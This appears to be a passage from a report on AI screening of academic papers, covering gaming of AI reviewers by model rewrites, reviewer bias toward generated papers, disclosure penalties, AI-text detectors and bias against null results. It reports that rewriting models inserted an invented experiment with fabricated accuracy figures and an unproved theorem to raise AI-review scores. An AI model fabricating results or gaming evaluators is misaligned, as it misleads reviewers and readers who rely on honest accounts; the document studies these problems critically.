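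Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, studied how companies responded to machine readers. The 2022 draft of their article covers 324,607 company reports from 2004 onwards. To estimate how many machine readers each company could expect, they counted past downloads by computers that fetched reports in large batches.

Companies that expected more machine readers produced reports that were easier for programs to process, for example by making tables easier to extract. When expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, machine readability was 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations higher. Other downloads showed no such relationship. This kind of steering is harmless and often helpful.

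Companies also changed their tone. Programs can judge a report's tone by counting negative words, and for years the usual list came from a general Harvard dictionary. It counted words such as "liability", which is neutral in accounting, as negative. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list designed for finance, which became a leading standard for programs. If companies were writing for machines, the companies with many machine readers should then have started to avoid words on the new list, but not words on the old one.

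Cao and colleagues found that after 2011, one standard deviation more machine downloads was associated with an extra fall of 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points in the new list's measure of negative language, about 5% of the average. The old list's measure did not fall, and in one version of the analysis it rose, so companies may have replaced words on the new list with synonyms that were only on the old one. Until 2011, the companies with the most and the fewest machine downloads had followed parallel trends.

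The researchers found a similar change after Google released BERT in 2018, a language model that interprets words in context. Companies whose investors used more AI reduced the negative tone that BERT detects. Some executives also adapt how they speak. Luke Ellis, chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, had coaching to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up.

Nobody assigned machine readers to companies at random, so the study cannot rule out every other explanation. But it is hard to find another that fits the timing and the contrast between the two word lists as well. The effect on tone is real but small, perhaps because companies have something to lose. It was stronger among companies that needed to raise money and weaker among those at greater risk of lawsuits. Researchers also have much to gain from acceptance, and few fear a lawsuit over a confident abstract,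 so they may hold back less than companies do.

Anyone can run a published word list on a draft before submitting it, just as they can with an open-weight model. Cao and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that companies' investor relations departments already test drafts on algorithms this way.

### What a 25-cent rewrite does to the score

Baumann and colleagues tested score gaming directly on research papers. They had AI reviewers score 60 random submissions to ICLR 2026 before and after a model rewrote them. Averaged across 24 combinations of four instruction sets, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, scores rose by 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The rise was statistically significant in nearly every combination. Rewriting a paper cost about $0.25. The rewrites involved no new experiments, and nobody checked them before the AI reviewers read them.

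The rewriting models were GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. Both also served as reviewers, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all three raised more scores than they lowered. GPT-5.4 was the more effective rewriter with every reviewer. A stronger model may screen better, but authors can also use one to rewrite their submissions.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that rewording only the abstract raised AI reviewers' scores, even with models they had not tuned the wording for.

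Baumann and colleagues found that most of the changes were stylistic. The average rewrite added 52 hedging words, such as "may" and "typically", and removed 29. It also added 34 words of emphasis, such as "strong" and "robust", and removed 23. The researchers then read five of the papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. The rewrite had added an experiment that never took place to one paper, with invented accuracy figures, and a theorem without a proof to another. An author who submitted either of these would be fabricating results, perhaps without knowing it. The study did not separate the effect of wording from that of invention, so wording alone could account for less than the full 0.45-point gain.

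The rewriting model also had the AI reviewer's comments on the original paper, so the result applies best to authors who can get the screener's feedback on a draft, either from a public model or from a journal that returns papers with reasons. Authors who rewrite without this feedback might gain less.

The experiment used only closed models, so the size of the gain on an open-weight screener is unknown. Many open-weight models already give nearly every paper a high score, which leaves less room for scores to rise. But small gains matter more when scores are close together. If a screener's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, an extra 0.45 points moves a paper from the middle of the ranking to ahead of about 77% of the others.

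### What happens when the venue raises the pass mark

Suppose a venue sends a paper to referees if the model scores it at least 6. A paper that scores 5.6 should fail, but a rewrite that adds 0.45 points brings it to 6.05 and it passes. When the venue notices, it raises the threshold to 6.45 to cancel the gain.

| | Score | Result with a pass mark of 6 | Result with a pass mark of 6.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
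| Weaker paper, original text | 5.6 | Fails | Fails |
| Weaker paper, rewritten | 6.05 | Passes | Fails |
| Better paper, original text | 6.2 | Passes | Fails |
| Better paper, rewritten | 6.65 | Passes | Passes |

The higher mark stops the weaker paper again, but it also falsely rejects the better paper if its author did not rewrite it. That author did nothing wrong, but will probably rewrite next time.

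If every author rewrites and every paper gains exactly 0.45 points, a venue that raises its pass mark by 0.45 passes the same papers as before. The authors gain nothing, but any who stop rewriting risk falling below the new mark. In practice the gains are uneven, and some scores in Baumann's experiment fell, so raising the mark would not restore the old ranking exactly.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) prove a general version of this result in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. They define the social burden of a rule as the average effort that people who deserve to pass would need to do so. Under fairly broad assumptions about this effort, an institution that guards against gaming to make its decisions more accurate also increases the burden. They recommend weighing accuracy against burden, which will often mean choosing a threshold between the one that ignores gaming and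 the one that maximises accuracy. In the example, a threshold of 6.15 would pass the better paper in its original form and stop the rewritten weaker one, but it would also pass a paper that rose from 5.75 to 6.2 after a rewrite.

Rewriting also burdens honest, careful authors more than careless ones. The twenty-five cents is trivial, but checking the whole rewritten paper and removing anything the model invented can take hours, and careless authors skip this step. Milli and colleagues show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate. In publishing, those groups might include researchers who have no colleagues to tell them that a rewrite helps.

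### Papers and reviews that sound alike

If many authors write for the same screener, their papers may start to resemble each other. Baumann and colleagues measured this with embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that a program can compare texts by meaning and wording. After the rewrites, the average similarity of abstracts and introductions across different papers rose 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529, where 1 is the maximum.

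The measurement is less precise than its sample size suggests. The researchers report 6,903 pairs, but 60 papers can form only 1,770 distinct pairs, so some papers must appear more than once. Authors who used different models might also produce more varied prose than the study's two models, which came from one company.

AI reviews are also more alike than human ones. The detection company Pangram classified 21% of ICLR 2026's 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated. Across papers, those reviews were about 4% more similar to each other than the remaining reviews were. The differences were larger when the researchers generated AI reviews themselves. For the same paper, AI reviews were 8.7% more similar to each other than human reviews were. Across different papers, GPT-5.1's reviews were 37% more similar than human reviews, and Claude's were 18% more similar.

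Some of this similarity arises because the researchers used the same prompt every time. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while no phrase appeared in even 1% of the AI-generated reviews that ICLR received. Embeddings also compare wording and subject matter, so two reviews can look similar while making different criticisms. But a venue would probably also use one prompt for every paper, so its screener may repeat itself as much as the experimental reviewers did.

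Authors can prepare for a reviewer whose questions are the same for every paper. If the screener's reviews nearly always include a question about how sensitive a method is to its settings, authors will add a paragraph on sensitivity, even in papers where it hardly matters. Papers would then become more alike in content as well as in style.

### Does rewriting simply make papers better?

A defender of the rewrites could say that the scores rose because the papers improved. Models can make a paper easier to read, and a clearer paper deserves a somewhat higher score. If the screener encourages thousands of authors to write more clearly, readers benefit.

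Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can help authors with readability and grammar. But they argue that their rewrites involved no human oversight or new experiments, that authors remain responsible for anything the model adds, and that papers would still become more alike even if each one became clearer. The lack of new experiments does not rule out real improvement, because an author can improve a paper a great deal by explaining the same experiments better. The invented results are stronger evidence against it. So are the changes in wording, because adding more words of both caution and emphasis is unlikely to make a paper clearer.

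Researchers could test this directly by giving human reviewers the original and rewritten papers without telling them which is which. If the reviewers' scores also rose by about 0.45 points, most of the gain would be real improvement. Baumann and colleagues did not run this test, so some of the gain may reflect real improvement.

Even a real improvement in a paper's prose can mislead a venue during prescreening. Clearer writing helps the venue if it exposes a serious flaw in the study, but it can also raise the score while the flaw remains, so that the venue sends referees a paper it should have screened out.

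### Human reviewers respond to style too

Style also influences human reviewers, who have well-documented biases. Many authors have always written with likely referees in mind, for instance by citing them. Rejecting a model for a weakness it shares with people may seem unfair.

Baumann and colleagues answer that human errors vary from referee to referee, while a model's errors are shared. Confident prose may impress one referee, irritate another, and go unnoticed by a third. If three referees' tastes are independent, averaging their scores reduces the typical error from taste by about 42%. Averaging does not remove shared errors, as in Bhargava and colleagues' panel, and a rewrite that works on the model will tend to work for every author at every venue that uses that model.

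Different models may also favor the same features in papers. In the sample of 60 papers, GPT-5.1's and Claude's scores correlated at 0.49, whereas two human reviewers' scores correlated at 0.14. This suggests that the two models agree partly on something other than what human reviewers value, although the sample is too small to be sure. If the models agreed more only because they measured the same quality more accurately than the human reviewers did, the correlation between a model's scores and a human's should be about 0.26 (the square root of 0.49 × 0.14), but it was 0.15.

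The final decisions at ICLR 2026 are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Among 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI-generated review, the average human score ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. Most ICLR reviews were not AI-generated, so the human averages probably drew on more reviews per paper, which would make them more reliable even if human and AI reviews were equally good.

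The contrast between scattered and shared errors is also less sharp than Baumann and colleagues suggest, because referees in the same field have similar training and read the same journals. If all of them prefer fluent English or fashionable topics, adding another referee does not remove the preference. Authors already write to suit such preferences.

Authors can test their drafts on a public screening model but not on the referees who will judge them. They could therefore exploit the model's biases much more thoroughly than a referee's, even if the model were no more biased than an average referee.

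## Whether screening by model rewards papers written by model

An author who can raise a paper's score by having a model rewrite it could also have the model write the whole paper. Critics of machine screening fear that this would start a loop:

1. Screening models score model-written papers higher than human-written papers of the same quality.
2. Authors learn this.
3. Generating a paper now costs less than writing one and gives it a better chance of passing.
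4. Submissions rise, the venue relies more heavily on its screener, and generating papers pays even better.

Researchers have tested the first step, with conflicting results. There is good evidence that generating a paper is cheap and that model-written submissions are rising quickly. The second step is still speculation. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) mentions that authors could exploit such a preference but does not report anyone doing so.

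### One hundred papers and their generated counterparts

In *LLM-REVAL*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested the first step with 100 human-written ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten topics. They gave each paper's keywords to a program built on two DeepSeek models, which searched the literature, chose an idea, designed experiments and wrote a paper. The program predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them. The researchers capped each predicted improvement at the improvement reported in the matching human paper, so that inventing better numbers could not give the generated papers an advantage.

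In the latest version of the study, three models reviewed both sets, and only one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is open-weight. Each model simulated a whole review process, including the authors' replies, and accepted papers with an average score of at least 6 out of 10.

| Reviewer | Average score (human / generated) | Accepted (human / generated) | Pairs won (human / generated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 5.69 / 5.86 | 49% / 71% | 19% / 42% |
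| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 / 5.77 | 47% / 56% | 19% / 47% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 / 5.79 | 47% / 71% | 29% / 43% |

All three models favoured the generated papers. The differences in score are small, but DeepSeek's gap of 0.17 points became 22 percentage points in acceptance, presumably because many papers scored close to 6. GPT-5.5 had the largest gap in scores but the smallest in acceptance, nine percentage points, which could be chance with 100 papers on each side. How much human authors lose therefore depends heavily on where the venue sets its pass mark.

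DeepSeek models also wrote the generated papers, so the open-weight reviewer may have favoured prose like its own. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the other two reviewers come from different companies.

The papers in each pair shared a topic but could differ in quality, so the generated ones might have deserved their higher scores. To check, Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs in which the generated paper outscored the human one by the most, about 0.8 points on average. Thirteen people with graduate-level training in computer science compared the papers without knowing who or what had written them, and two people judged each pair. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the generated one in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

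Those percentages amount to 17 judgements against 10, which could be chance. Disagreement was also more likely because the check used the pairs with the largest gaps, where any screener's mistakes in favour of generated papers are likely to be largest. The check shows that people did not share the models' strongest preferences, but not how they would have judged the other 85 pairs.

A venue should worry about the acceptance rates even without the human check. DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 71 of 100 papers whose experiments never took place. Human referees who saw only the text might have missed this too, but an editor with doubts can ask for the data.

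### Why generating papers can pay without a preference

Wording may account for much of the gap in scores. When Li and colleagues had a model polish human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the reported results, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 once the model had polished 40% of the text. This 0.25-point rise is about as large as the gaps between human and generated papers, and is consistent with the gains Baumann and colleagues found from rewriting. An author with real research can therefore get most of the benefit by having a model polish the paper, without generating all of it.

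Generating papers is attractive mainly because it is cheap. Each generated paper required about 500,000 input tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads). At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that costs 50 cents, plus a charge for the text the model writes. Real experiments would cost more, often far more. Without them, generation is cheap enough that an author does not need a screener that favours generated papers. If only three in ten pass, someone who submits ten still gets three to the referees, in less time than most researchers need for one, so the third step of the loop can happen without the first.

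### Favouritism or leniency towards weak papers

Sharma and colleagues looked for favouritism in more than 125,000 pairs of real papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text came from a model, and called a text "assisted" if the estimate exceeded 15%. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, assisted reviews scored unassisted papers 0.25 points higher than unassisted reviews did, and assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The difference looks like a 0.38-point bonus for assisted papers.

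Most of the bonus disappeared when the researchers compared assisted and human reviews of the same paper. The remaining difference of about 0.10 points is only weak evidence of favouritism, and accepted papers showed no clear sign of it. Sharma and colleagues conclude that assisted reviews give higher scores to weak papers in general, and that weak papers are more often assisted. Of the papers that a separate human reviewer scored 3 or lower, 6.2% were assisted, compared with 2.2% of those scored 8 or higher.

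They then had GPT-4o write reviews without human involvement. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7. On a sample of ICLR 2025 papers, its scores were higher than human reviewers' scores by 2.25 points for assisted papers and 1.62 points for the others. Among accepted papers, this difference disappeared too.

This is the best evidence against the first step, but it is not conclusive, because most of the assisted papers probably reported research by people, whereas *LLM-REVAL* tested papers that a model had produced from start to finish.

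The result is also less reassuring for a venue than it sounds, because machine screening can help generated papers without favouring their prose. It does so if the screener is lenient towards weak papers and generated papers are weak more often than others. Human reviewers scored weak assisted papers about a point lower than other weak papers, though some of the assisted ones may have been worse. The reviewers did not mark down strong assisted papers. Replacing them with a lenient model would therefore mostly help people who generate weak papers.

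### More manuscripts after authors adopt language models

The fourth step begins with a rise in submissions. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), including Ginsparg, studied 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and humanities). The researchers checked each abstract for signs of language model use and took an author's first flagged paper as the date of adoption. They then compared the author's later output with that of similar authors who had not adopted a model.

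After researchers adopted language models, their output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, ranging from 43% on arXiv to 89% on bioRxiv. For researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, they ranged from 24% to 46%. Names are a crude guide to someone's first language, but one would expect this pattern if the models mainly save time on writing in English.

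The study does not prove that the models caused the whole increase. Researchers chose whether to use them, and those who did may already have been about to publish more. An author with many papers also has more chances to have one flagged for model use, which affects the measured date of adoption. On the other hand, the data end in June 2024, and newer models can do much more of the work on a paper.

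Model-written text has become much more common since then. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) ran the commercial detector Pangram on the titles and abstracts of computer science papers on arXiv. The share it flagged rose from 2.7% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2025 among papers reporting new research, and from 7.4% to 43.3% among review and position papers. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that generated research papers still outnumber generated review and position papers by almost six to one, because there are far more research papers overall. arXiv's restriction on reviews therefore doesn't cover most generated papers.

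A flagged abstract does not mean that a model wrote the rest of the paper. The rise also does not show that the loop is operating, because most of it came before large venues had begun to score merit with language models. Models making writing easier is probably enough to explain it. If venues now respond by giving models more power to reject papers, the loop could add to the rise.

### When complex writing stops being a good sign

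Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether good writing is still a sign of careful research, using a standard readability formula that treats long sentences and long words as complex. Among preprints without signs of a language model, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among model-assisted preprints, those with more complex writing were less likely to. The same reversal appeared with promotional language and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

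Publication by June 2024 is an imperfect measure of quality, especially for preprints that were only a few months old. But the ICLR scores, which do not have this problem, gave the same result.

A screener that learned from older papers to associate complex writing with merit would make its worst mistakes on model-assisted papers, because it would add points for complexity to the ones that human reviewers tend to rate lower. This could be one reason the model that Konan and colleagues trained became much less accurate on papers from 2026.

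Retraining on newer papers would only partly fix the problem, because complexity is still a good sign in papers that people wrote themselves, even though it is a bad sign in model-assisted ones. If half the submissions were model-assisted and the two relationships were equally strong, complexity would be almost useless to the screener unless it could first identify which papers a model had helped to write.

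Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer rely on the writing may pay more attention to an author's reputation or university. That would hurt many of the researchers language models have helped most.

### What authors lose by disclosing AI use

ICLR 2027 requires every submission to include a section on AI use. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) tested whether disclosing AI use honestly hurts a paper's reviews. They changed only this section in 150 ICLR 2027 submissions, using up to nine statements that ranged from no AI use to a paper written entirely by AI. Six AI reviewers then produced 23,652 reviews. Five were closed Claude and Gemini models, and the sixth was Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text.

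A statement disclosing AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change any reviewer's rating. The average changes ranged from −0.07 to +0.13 on a 0–10 scale. But when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text while the authors reviewed each step, three of the six reviewers gave significantly lower ratings. The largest drop was 0.48 points, from Gemini 4 Argon. When the statement said that AI had done everything, all six reviewers lowered their ratings, by 0.22 to 4.12 points.

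Leysen and colleagues also simulated a venue that accepts the top 27.4% of papers on one AI reviewer's rating. If a single accepted paper disclosed using an agent while all the others claimed to have used no AI, the reviewers that penalised agents rejected it 8 to 18 percentage points more often than a repeat review alone would. The effect might be smaller if many authors disclosed using agents, because a venue that accepts a fixed share of papers compares them with each other.

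A screener that rewards model-written prose and penalises authors who admit to using an agent would encourage dishonesty. An author who has an agent do the research but reports only "language polishing" keeps the benefit and avoids the penalty. Disclosure is already patchy. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate that, in early 2025, about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. In 24 of the 160 ICLR papers they drew, the authors did report that AI had done some of the research largely by itself, and a biased screener would punish them for it.

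Leysen and colleagues argue that even when a reviewer has good reason to doubt experiments run by an agent, that doubt should lead to a closer look at the data and code, and that these reviewers lowered their ratings without checking either. They suggest that venues require the statement but hide it from the AI reviewer. This is easy to do and removes the penalty at that stage, while editors can still use the statement to decide which papers need closer checking. They tested only one wording for each level of AI use, and the results may not carry over to an open-weight screener.

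### Rejecting papers because a model wrote them

Some venues do the opposite and screen out model-written text. The position paper track of NeurIPS 2026 required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The chairs reported (NeurIPS, 2026) that they rejected 178 of 969 submissions (18.4%) without review and said they would reject another 123 unless the authors provided evidence of their own work.

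The chairs used Pangram, which splits a paper into passages, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 0.75. A paper's score is the share of its passages that the program flags. With the usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of the papers scored at least 90%. The chairs worried that a few generated sentences could cause the program to flag a whole passage, so they switched to passages of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell to 12.7%.

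Those scores led to rejection in three ways:

- 77 papers scored at least 90%, which was enough by itself.
- 79 scored at least 80% and had an author with another rejected paper or several single-author submissions.
- 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or had not declared it.

For the first group, the detector worked as a gate. The 123 other papers scored from 80% to just under 90%, and their authors could appeal by showing a version history in which the main ideas came before the AI edits. The third rule gave authors a reason to be honest about AI use, because declaring it made a paper scoring between 50% and 80% safer.

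The chairs cite audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean about one wrongly flagged paper in 969. Pangram also gave each of 159 papers from a 2022 conference a score below 50%. So probably few of the rejected authors had written their papers without AI. It is harder to tell whether any had used it only in ways that the rules allowed. In the chairs' own test, Pangram did not flag copy-editing or translation by a model, but the test used only ten short passages.

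A larger study, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. In it, Gemini 3 Flash edited 642 published abstracts to improve their prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 38% and 49%. Neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. The instructions asked for at least some changes and did not limit the model to grammar, so many of the edits may have gone beyond what NeurIPS calls copy-editing. But an author who asks a chatbot to improve an abstract may well get the same kind of rewrite and believe it is allowed.

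### New models and old detectors

A detector also has to work on text from new models. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba models rewrite 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on these rewrites and set each one to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

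Detectors trained on a given model version caught nearly all of that version's rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions still caught at least 85% of rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. For the other two, they caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026. These two versions differed most in vocabulary from their company's earlier models. A detector that has worked well for years can therefore fail when a new model comes out.

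A venue could respond by running a separate detector for every version and rejecting the human-written label if any one of them flags the paper. This caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If the 23 detectors had made mistakes independently, they would have flagged about 21%. A single detector trained on all the versions together flagged 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

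Pangram makes a similar choice. The version that NeurIPS used flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, but it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. NeurIPS had screened its papers before Muse-Glimmer came out, so the Muse-Glimmer misses did not affect its decisions. Pangram has since replaced this version with one that also rarely flags human writing. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the new version flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from before machine-written text was common.

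If a venue uses a cautious detector like this, most of the authors it catches will have used a model. But it will catch papers generated by some models and hardly any generated by others, so some authors will get through just because they happened to use a different model.

### Authors who write in a second language

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) reported that early detectors often mistook the writing of non-native English speakers for machine text. One of the seven detectors in that study flagged nearly 98% of a set of English exam essays by Chinese students, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a test of sixteen detectors, published this year, in which essays by learners of English were still more often labeled as machine-written.

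For research papers, the rate of false flags depends almost entirely on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing service. The share of pre-ChatGPT manuscripts wrongly flagged as AI-written ranged from 0% for a detector called Binoculars to 100% for one of the simplest methods. Professional human editing lowered the rate for one detector from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised it for another from 25.2% to 31.6%. The study shows that many detectors are unusable on such papers, but it had no native speakers for comparison and so cannot show whether detectors treat non-native authors worse. One of its authors works for the editing service.

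Commercial detectors appear to do much better, though some of the figures come from the companies that sell them. Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.02% on longer texts by non-native speakers, compared with 1.4% for its competitor Turnitin. At those rates, Pangram would wrongly flag 2 of 10,000 such texts and Turnitin would wrongly flag 140.

If a venue rejected model-edited prose, non-native speakers would be at a disadvantage even if its detector never flagged unassisted writing. They have the most to gain from language help, and Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest increases in output among researchers who probably write in a second language. A researcher in Seoul who uses a model to improve her English may produce the kind of text that Pangram flagged in the study by Karr and colleagues. They recommend treating a detector's score as weak evidence and also looking at drafts,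 disclosures and the author's explanation of the work.

### What harm remains if the paper is right

A paper written by a model can be sound. Elazar and Antoniak mention fully generated papers that scored high enough in review for a workshop. Leysen and colleagues disclose that Claude wrote the code for their study, helped design the experiments and drafted the text, while they made the main decisions and reviewed every step. Models may also help authors find work they would have missed. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers cited more books and slightly newer, less-cited papers after adopting language models. The extra papers include useful findings, which is why He and colleagues welcome them.

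The NeurIPS chairs argue that generated text does harm even when its content is right, because a reader cannot tell whether the authors checked it. If 95 of 100 generated papers are correct, referees still have to check all 100 to find the five that are wrong, which is work the authors should have done before submitting. This extra work comes from the missing checks, not from the model's prose. Authors who provide their data, code and drafts remove much of it, while authors who write every word themselves but never check their calculations create the same work for referees.

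The chairs also worry about credit. If a model supplied the ideas, its users may get jobs or grants for work they did not do. That is unfair to other researchers and misleads employers, but it does not make the paper less useful to readers. Honest disclosure would largely solve this problem, which is another reason a screener should not penalize papers for disclosing a model's use.

A ban is easier to defend for position papers than for most others. A position paper consists almost entirely of its argument, and the chairs worry that a model's fluent version can depart from what the authors meant. The main contribution of a clinical trial or a proof is its data or reasoning, which readers can check no matter who wrote the text. Rejecting a sound trial because a model wrote it up would deprive the venue's readers of the result to save referees a few hours.

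## Whether screening by model discourages null results

If a screening model gave lower scores to studies that found no effect, authors would have a reason to disguise such findings or leave them unpublished. Researchers and journals already filter out most null results, and a model might filter out more. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly on an open-weight model. Some indirect evidence suggests that it would happen, and some suggests the opposite.

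### What readers learn from a null result

A null result means that a study did not detect the effect it tested for, though the effect may still exist. How much readers learn from it depends on the confidence interval, the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval includes zero, researchers call the result not statistically significant.

In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) describe a hypothetical trial that gave $8,000 each to 594 of 1,188 low-income students to see whether more would finish a degree. In one version, the money raised the completion rate by 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. The table compares this trial with three other invented trials of the same programme. The replication repeats an earlier trial that reported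 a rise of 6.6 points.

| | Estimated rise (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary null result | 1.1 | −4.6 to 6.8 |
| Precise estimate near zero | 0.2 | −1.4 to 1.8 |
| Failed replication | 0.5 | −1.9 to 2.9 |
| Uninformative study | 1.1 | −16.5 to 18.7 |

All four trials' intervals include zero, but the trial with the precise estimate nearly settles the question. Even if the true rise were 1.8 points, the programme would need about 56 grants, costing more than $440,000, to produce one extra graduate.

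The failed replication corrects the earlier trial's estimate of 6.6 points, because its interval excludes that figure. The money may still help, since an effect of one or two points would fit both sets of data.

An ordinary null result is most useful when combined with other studies. Suppose the true effect is 3 points and many teams run trials with a standard error of 2.9. An estimate must exceed about 5.7 points to be significant. About 18% of the trials will produce a significant estimate, and those estimates will average about 7.2 points. If journals published only those trials, readers would think the money was more than twice as effective as it is.

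The uninformative study has only about 120 students, and its data fit anything from serious harm to a huge benefit. A venue could reasonably send it back, but the reason should be the width of the interval. If the same small trial had found a rise of 20 points, its interval would run from 2.4 to 37.6. That result would be significant but hardly more informative. A screener that passed it and stopped the other would be selecting on the result. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, similarly distinguishes studies with flawed methods from sound experiments with a negative outcome, and considers the sound experiments almost always worth publishing.

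### How people already filter null results

*It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) used language models, checked against expert coders, to classify 101,475 articles published in 156 political science journals since 2010. Of the articles that used statistics, fewer than 2% reported only null findings in the abstract, and over 90% highlighted at least one significant result.

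Some of that gap would exist without any filter, because researchers tend to test ideas they have reason to believe. If one study in five had null results, significant results would have to be about 11 times as likely to be published as null ones to give a published ratio of 90 significant to 2 null. If seven in ten had null results, the factor would be about 105. Briggs and colleagues' model gives a factor of at least ten under generous assumptions and around 100 under assumptions they find more realistic.

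Their data cannot separate what authors do from what journals do, but other evidence suggests that much of the loss happens before submission. Lee cites a study that found that about two-thirds of the null results from a set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation were never written up.

Emery, O'Donnell and Dhand (2025) surveyed more than 11,000 researchers for the publisher Springer Nature. According to the publisher's summary, *What 11,000 researchers said about null results*, 85% thought it important to share null results. Of those who had produced some, 68% had shared them in some form, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal. People who care about null results were probably more likely to answer, so the true percentages may be lower.

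Authors may be too pessimistic about journals accepting null results. In the survey, 82% agreed that journals are less likely to accept them. Yet among researchers who had submitted a paper based mainly on null results, 58% said a journal had accepted their latest one, and 18% said a journal had rejected it before peer review. The survey has no matching figures for positive results, and some of the accepted papers had been through several journals. Researchers also presumably submit their strongest null results.

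Chopra and colleagues measured the penalty in an experiment that showed 480 economists four invented studies each. They randomly varied whether a study's main estimate was large and significant or close to zero, and kept the sample size and standard error the same. The economists judged the null versions 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published, a drop of about a quarter, and rated them lower for quality and importance. Journal editors penalized null results about as much as doctoral students did.

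Part of the penalty seems to come from misjudging precision. In a second experiment, doctoral students and early-career researchers rated the null results as much less precise, although the standard errors were identical. The economists also thought a null result was even harder to publish when it was surprising because experts had predicted a large effect.

These are opinions about imaginary studies, and only 3.4% of the invited economists took part. A test with 127 conference reviewers found a smaller problem. Discover Magazine reported that they scored the significant version of an abstract about one point out of ten higher than the non-significant version. The researchers doubted that this had much effect on acceptance rates at that conference.

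A language model could make the filter against null results stricter because it learned from a literature with few failures, because its rubric rewards contribution and impact, or because authors expect it to score them low.

### Training on a literature with few failures

Lee hypothesizes that a model trained on published science, where most papers report success, may be poor at recognizing studies that are likely to fail. To test this, Lee proposes giving models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, without the outcomes, and having them estimate how likely each trial was to succeed. Lee expects the models to overestimate the chances of the trials that failed.

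Even if models were inclined to predict success, they would not necessarily score null results lower. A model with that tendency might treat a null result as a sign of poor methods, as some people seem to, or as a valuable surprise. The test would have to measure scores as well as predictions.

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to estimate how much automated research could amplify the bias. In psychology, about 92% of published hypotheses appear successful, but only about 36% of studies replicated in a large test, a gap of 56 percentage points. Chauhan multiplies assumed bias factors of 1.4 for finding literature, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for automated evaluation, and concludes that the whole process amplifies the distortion 2.18 times.

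The calculation shows how small biases could build up, but it is not evidence about screeners. Chauhan based the evaluation multiplier of 1.2 on models' preferences for longer answers and answers in certain positions, not on how they score null results. Multiplying the gap by all three multipliers gives 1.22, although a gap between two proportions cannot exceed 1. Chauhan therefore calls the result an index and says the multipliers are not direct measurements.

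In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide measurements, though mostly of how models generate ideas. They gave 26 language models the research puzzles from recent preprints and asked for hypotheses. The preprints' authors had predicted no effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model predicted no effect much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had predicted no effect, none of the models did. Bao and colleagues think the shortage of null results in the training text may be one cause.

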